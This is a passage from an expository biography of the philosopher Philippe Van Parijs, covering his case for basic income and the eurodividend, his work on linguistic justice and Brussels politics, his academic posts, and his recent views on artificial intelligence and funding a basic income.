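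Maximising opportunity also does not by itself justify paying people unconditionally. Van der Veen and Groot point out that the state could spend the same revenue on "basic wage packages", combinations of work and income that everyone could take up. These would give the worst-off some options that a cash grant does not. Van Parijs and Vanderborght concede that the leximin rule does not settle the choice between the two schemes, and that "real freedom for all" is therefore a somewhat misleading label. They appeal instead to neutrality, and compare paying people to work with paying them to pray or to jump on one foot. The comparison will persuade only readers who already think that doing useful work gives people no special claim on the common fund.

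White later moved closer to Van Parijs. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (White, 2006), he found that three replies to the objection, including one based on inherited assets, were powerful when taken together. He still thought other reasons of justice might favour attaching conditions.

### *Basic Income* and the eurodividend

In 2017 Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght published *Basic Income: A Radical Proposal for a Free Society and a Sane Economy*. Only six pages present their philosophical justification, and the rest cover history, economics and politics. They used a quarter of GDP per head as a reference level, without claiming that every country should start there. The initiators of the 2016 Swiss referendum had suggested 39 percent, and Finland's experiment of 2017–2018 paid about 17 percent. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would begin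 closer to the Finnish level.

They now describe the common fund more broadly than Van Parijs did in 1995. In their view, most income in rich countries is a gift, much of it from the ingenuity and labour of earlier generations, and people capture it very unequally through their jobs and property. This makes the case less dependent on theories of unemployment and brings it closer to what White accepted in 1997, when he exempted wealth left by the dead from his work requirement.

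The 2017 book also takes up the Collectif's point about bad jobs, and Del Bò stresses the bargaining power that a basic income would give each worker. In an interview with the Italian newspaper *il manifesto*, Van Parijs gave the example of the former labour minister Elsa Fornero and her cleaner. With a basic income, Fornero would work as much as before, but the cleaner might cut her hours to collect her children earlier, and Fornero would have to pay her more to keep her.

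As in the 1994 plan, existing benefits would shrink by the amount of the grant, and the state would tax income from the first euro. Widerquist and colleagues illustrate this with a grant of 6,000 dollars a year and a flat tax of one third. Someone earning 18,000 dollars pays 6,000 in tax and breaks even, while someone earning 30,000 pays 10,000 and is a net contributor. Rich people would also receive the grant, but they would pay for it through their taxes. Van Parijs explains in his 2003 article *L'allocation universelle* that including them helps the poor, because more poor people take up a benefit that everyone gets and there is no shame in receiving it.

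Nobody knows how high a basic income could be. Preliminary results from Finland suggested a slight rise in employment, but the experiment included only people who were unemployed at the start and did not raise their taxes to pay for the grant. Van Parijs and Vanderborght therefore recommend starting with a partial basic income, for example half of what a couple gets in social assistance, and keeping top-ups for those who need more. This partly answers Elster's objection about prediction, since people can support a small grant for its immediate benefits even if they doubt that a full one will ever be possible.

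Van Parijs also proposed a "eurodividend", a basic income for every legal resident of the European Union or the eurozone. It would average about 200 euros a month, with more in countries where living costs are higher, and value added tax would fund it. In *The Eurodividend* (Van Parijs, 2013) he compares the EU with the United States, where money flows automatically to states in recession and people move more readily to find work. The eurodividend would give the EU some of those automatic transfers. *The Euro-Dividend*, a later essay by Van Parijs, adds that people in poorer countries would have less reason to emigrate, that national welfare systems could better withstand competition for capital and skilled workers, and that every resident would see a benefit from the Union.

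*A more just union* (Sangiovanni, 2022) challenges the view of European justice behind this proposal and considers reinsurance as an alternative. The Union would then support national welfare systems when they came under strain, instead of paying individuals directly.

Van Parijs also supported a European citizens' initiative, launched in 2020, for unconditional basic incomes in the member states, but it did not collect the million signatures it needed. According to the European Commission's *New initiative calling for unconditional basic income* (2026), the Commission registered another initiative for basic incomes in the member states on 7 July 2026 and gave the organisers six months to start collecting signatures. Unlike the eurodividend, these basic incomes would not by themselves move money between countries.

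## The Hoover Chair, Harvard, Oxford and public work since 1991

Van Parijs wrote *Real Freedom for All* and much of his later work on basic income at the Hoover Chair of Economic and Social Ethics, a research centre at UCLouvain. According to UCLouvain's *Présentation*, the university appointed him professor in its faculty of economic, social and political sciences in 1991 and asked him to set up the Chair. He directed it until 2016.

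The Chair is named after Herbert Hoover, an American engineer who later became President of the United States. When the German army occupied Belgium in 1914 and food ran short, Hoover, then in London, organised supplies with the Belgian banker Emile Francqui, as the University Foundation's *History* recounts. After the war, money left over from the relief work went into Belgian universities and scholarships. One result was the Hoover Foundation for the Development of the University of Louvain, which UCLouvain's archives date to 1926 and which funded the Chair.

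The Chair's task is to bring ethical questions into the faculty's teaching and research, and to contribute to a clear and informed public debate about them. Van Parijs built an international team from several disciplines, whose internal research seminar had met 434 times by April 2018. The Chair also holds lunchtime debates on current questions. The 216th, in December 2025, was about whether Belgium should spend 5 percent of its GDP on defence. UCLouvain's *Midis de l'éthique antérieurs* (2026) also lists a debate on whether individual wealth should be limited, with a historian of Belgian taxation and the first Belgian member of Millionaires for Humanity.

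Van Parijs no longer directs the Chair, although he is still called its director in many short biographies, including those from the publisher LannooCampus and the transport company Transdev. He became professor emeritus in 2016, and the Chair marked his departure and its twenty-fifth anniversary with a conference that October. It also held an afternoon event in his honour in December 2017, titled "Can a philosopher retire?" He continued to teach two courses at UCLouvain until 2023, one on political thought with Vanderborght and one on political philosophy and the European Union with the historian Luuk van Middelaar.

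### Visiting posts and the Francqui Prize

While he ran the Chair, Van Parijs was also a regular visiting professor at Harvard from 2004 to 2008 and at Oxford from 2011 to 2015. UCLouvain's current biography gives these dates, but another version on its site and the French conference Les Rencontres Économiques have him at Harvard until 2010. He taught in the philosophy department at Harvard, and at Oxford he belonged to the law faculty and was a senior research fellow at Nuffield College. Since 2006 he has been a special guest professor at KU Leuven, the Dutch-speaking half of the old University of Louvain, which split along language lines.

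Amartya Sen pressed Van Parijs to stay at Harvard and G. A. Cohen pressed him to stay at Oxford, but he says in Van Parijs and Chesta that he had never considered either. Cohen died in 2009, so his attempt must have come before the Oxford post began. Van Parijs grew up in Brussels speaking both French and Dutch, and felt that his place was in Belgium because he could hope to help reconcile the two language communities there. He compares himself with Charles Taylor, who grew up in Montreal with English and French and gave up an Oxford chair to return there. When Van Parijs gave the Charles Taylor Lectures in Montreal in March 2025, he called them "Réconcilier les solitudes", after one of Taylor's own titles. He also sees a parallel in their philosophy, since Taylor promoted continental thought among English-speaking philosophers and he has tried to establish English-style political philosophy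 on the continent.

By then Belgium had given him its most generous scientific award, the Francqui Prize, named after Hoover's partner in the relief work. An international jury recommended him in April 2001, and Prince Philippe, now King of the Belgians, presented the prize that June. In its report for the Francqui Foundation, the jury called him "one of the foremost philosophers of social justice in the contemporary world". It praised him for drawing on several disciplines and for engaging with practical questions of human well-being, in Belgium and internationally.

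The fourteen jurors came from many fields. Four were psychologists, one held a chair in Armenian studies, and the chairman, Renée Fox, was a sociologist. Only a few could have judged Van Parijs's arguments as specialists, and the jury's report relies partly on his standing among eminent philosophers, economists and political scientists. One of those few was the economist Samuel Bowles, whom the September Group also co-opted.

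### *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*

Van Parijs's other major book, *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), is about how people with different languages can share a country or a continent. He begins by explaining why English keeps spreading. Suppose a Finn, a Pole and a Spaniard meet. If they want nobody left out, they will pick the language that the weakest speaker among them knows best, even if two of them would be more at ease in another. In Europe that language is usually English. People also put more effort into learning a language they expect to use often, so each meeting held in English gives others a reason to learn it, which makes later meetings more likely to be in English.

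Van Parijs welcomes the spread of a common language and would like it to go faster, mainly for political reasons. A proposal like the eurodividend asks Germans and Greeks to share income, and he thinks they will accept this only if they can argue directly and have to justify themselves to each other, as fellow citizens do. Diplomats and business people have always found ways to talk across borders, and a common language would let trade unionists, pensioners and the unemployed do so too. It can at most help, though, since the United States has a common language and still redistributes less than most of Western Europe.

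English is the common language because of history, and its native speakers benefit without the work of learning it. Van Parijs thinks they should pay part of the cost, in proportion to what they gain. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 20 million people learn the language of 60 million others at a cost of 900 euros each, or 18 billion euros in total. Each learner can now talk to 60 million more people, and each native speaker to 20 million more. Every new pair of people who can talk to each other has one member from each group, so the two groups as a whole gain equally. Each group should therefore bear half the cost, 9 billion euros. Each learner would pay 450 euros, and each native speaker would pay 150 euros.

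This could justify a language tax on English-speaking countries. Van Parijs does not expect any of them to agree to it, so he suggests that everyone else compensate themselves by freely using English-language material on the internet, even where the law requires payment. This remedy is imprecise because the loss falls on particular authors and companies. The formula also assigns the same debt to a British cleaner who has gained little from the spread of English as to a London publisher.

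Native speakers also have a better chance of getting jobs where fluent English matters. Van Parijs would rather remove this advantage than compensate people who lack it. He wants everyone to learn English early and well. He also wants broadcasters to subtitle foreign films instead of dubbing them, because children in countries that use subtitles pick up English from television at almost no cost.

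### A territory for each language

If everyone learns English, smaller languages may seem doomed, and their speakers may feel looked down on. Van Parijs proposes a territorial solution, in which the local community in each region may use its own language in public schools, administration and politics, and expect people who settle there to learn it. These rules would not apply to what people speak at home or among friends.

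He thinks such rules have to be compulsory because good manners work against small languages. When a Dutch speaker and a French speaker meet and only one of them knows the other's language, they use the language both know. If the same side always gives way, its language slowly declines, even if nobody intends it. The Canadian political scientist Jean Laponce had observed that languages compete hardest where people are kindest to one another. Van Parijs wants to protect small languages out of equal respect for their speakers. He does not think linguistic diversity is valuable in itself, and he accepts that a community may give up its language if it finds keeping it too burdensome.

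Critics of the first half of this programme say that Americans and the British dominate a world that works in English. Van Parijs accepts much of this criticism about universities. He told Chesta that social scientists often know more about the United States than about their own country, and that scholars with other native languages struggle to publish in international journals. But he thinks it would be a mistake "to whisper in our respective languages", since nobody outside a small community would hear. He calls English a megaphone, and says scholars elsewhere should use it to study other questions, by other methods, and to give their own part of the world the attention it deserves.

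This is a good reply to the claim that English carries a particular set of ideas. It is less help to a scholar whose article an editor rejects for its style or for being about Belgium. Better teaching may eventually solve the problem of style, but whether journals accept articles about Belgium depends on who edits them.

### Brussels and Belgium

The territorial rule suits Flanders, where the public language is Dutch, and most of Wallonia, where it is French. It does not fit Brussels, where both languages are official and many residents are immigrants or European officials who grew up with neither. Most of Van Parijs's practical work on language has been about Brussels.

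In 2012 he started the Marnix Plan for a Multilingual Brussels with Alex Housen and Anna Sole Mena. It encourages people to learn French, Dutch and English from an early age, and parents to pass on any other language they speak. Since 2020 he has chaired the Brussels Council for Multilingualism, an advisory body set up by the regional government. The council published his *Bruxsel Babel* in 2024, and in a column that year he argued that every street could be a language school. The city held its first multilingualism week in February 2026. That month *The Brussels Times* interviewed him about a truly multilingual Brussels, under a headline suggesting that it might even make the city cleaner.

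He has also tried to change how Belgians vote. Belgian parties mostly seek votes in only one language community, so politicians who govern the whole country have little reason to care what voters outside that community think of them. In 2005 he co-founded the Pavia Group, which proposes that voters throughout Belgium elect some members of the federal parliament together. In 2008 he and the economist Paul De Grauwe started Re-Bel, a forum for rethinking Belgium's institutions in their European context. As in his case for English, he wants people who share a government to have to persuade one another.

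French-speaking and Dutch-speaking politicians in Brussels must each form a majority before the region can have a government. By the end of January 2026, 600 days after the elections of June 2024, they had still failed to do so. Van Parijs wrote in *De Standaard* that they would be guilty of the region's suicide if they did not stop bickering. He and seven colleagues had already written a position paper on a new electoral system, published in *Brussels Studies* in November 2025. In March 2026 the same eight wrote that Brussels deserved better than a "forced marriage" between two majorities formed separately.

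His most visible success began with "Picnic the Streets", a May 2012 article urging people to reclaim the traffic-choked centre of Brussels by sitting down in the road to eat. They did so, without permission, on the boulevard in front of the old stock exchange. According to UCLouvain, this civil disobedience movement led to the decision to make the central boulevards car-free. The city closed them to cars in 2015. Residents had complained about the traffic for years, so the article probably helped mainly by giving people who already agreed a date and a place to protest.

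### "Responsible inexpertise"

Van Parijs is a philosopher who also writes about traffic and electoral law, and he defends working outside his field as "responsible inexpertise". In Van Parijs and Chesta, he says that the range of questions each academic can answer as an expert keeps shrinking. Universities now hire and promote people on their publication records, which he thinks leaves less room for favouritism but also leads researchers to choose topics for the sake of publishing. But a public question such as migration concerns demographers, economists, sociologists and linguists at once. He thinks it would be irresponsible for academics to speak only about what they had studied themselves, because the public and politicians would then have to put the pieces together alone.

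Van Parijs argues that academics should therefore go beyond their first-hand knowledge, relying on colleagues in neighbouring fields to inform and correct them. They should also say what ought to be done, and state the value judgements behind their advice. In return, they must look for sensible objections, admit inconvenient facts and avoid wishful thinking. He warns that academics who neglect these duties use up their universities' credibility and invite a "brutal backlash".

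In 2001 the University Foundation, a meeting place for scholars from all Belgian universities that Hoover and Francqui initiated in 1920, invited Van Parijs to organise a yearly Ethical Forum on the problems academics face. UCLouvain's *The Ethical Forum of the University Foundation* lists sixteen editions up to 2017, on subjects such as patents, university rankings and scientific fraud. The second, in 2003, was about how far higher education should move to English. The third dealt with the rights and duties of academics in public debate, and the sixteenth with their place in a "post-truth era".

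The weak point of Van Parijs's rule is that academics mostly have to enforce it themselves. Referees will criticize an economist's careless article on economics, but nobody referees a newspaper column. Van Parijs tests the rule hardest when he writes about war. In 2025 he and three co-authors published an article, "If you want peace, prepare for peace", and in March 2026 he debated on Belgian radio whether to negotiate with Vladimir Putin. His political philosophy bears on what a just peace would be, but much less on what Putin would accept.

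At seventy-five, he chairs BIEN's advisory board, in addition to his work with the multilingualism council and his guest professorship at KU Leuven. He has also written regular columns for *The Brussels Times* since 2022.

### Artificial intelligence

Interviewers now often ask Van Parijs about artificial intelligence, because technology executives have endorsed basic income as a response to it. The worry was familiar to him, since the Collectif's 1984 scenario had already assumed mass technological unemployment. In *What Does Global Justice Look Like in the 21st Century?*, an October 2025 interview with the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he discussed the prospects and need for a basic income in the age of AI, as well as migration, on which he has written more recently.

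He was more specific in Brussels on 17 February 2026, when he recorded a live podcast with the journalist James Kanter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had helped fund an experiment that gave a thousand people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month between 2020 and 2023, with no obligations. EU Scream's *Freedom in the Age of the Algorithm* calls it the most important experiment so far into how a basic income could work. Like Finland's experiment, the American one left out the taxes needed to fund a permanent scheme.

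Van Parijs considers Altman's later proposals deeply flawed because they would not protect people against the misfortunes that a basic income is meant to cover. Under these proposals, the public would get a share of the wealth that AI is supposed to bring and in exchange let companies innovate without limits. That share would be worth least if the AI boom failed, whereas the grant in *Real Freedom for All* has to be one that the state can keep paying. The public would also give up control over AI in return for money that may never come.

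AI raises a harder problem for his theory. In 1995 he expected most of the funding to come from employment rents, the extra pay that people get because good jobs are scarce. If AI makes good jobs scarcer but leaves them well paid, those who still have one owe the others more, and his argument becomes stronger. If it replaces most workers, there will be few wages left to tax, and the state will have to tax the profits of whoever owns the machines. The broader justification he and Vanderborght gave in 2017, that most income is a gift from earlier generations, works better in this second case because it applies to profits as easily as to wages.

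Van Parijs still considers work important. In a July 2024 interview with *Die Zeit*, he said that the overwhelming majority of people want to achieve something, and the newspaper took its headline from that remark. This fits his original case for basic income as an answer to unemployment.

In June 2026 he lectured on AI at the Einstein Forum in Potsdam. In the abstract, *Real Freedom Today*, Van Parijs (2026) asks what Europeans who accept his idea of justice should think about AI development, immigration and the war in Ukraine. He says that much depends on whom the "all" in "real freedom for all" includes. For example, a tax on AI profits that paid for a grant to every European would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to the same software.
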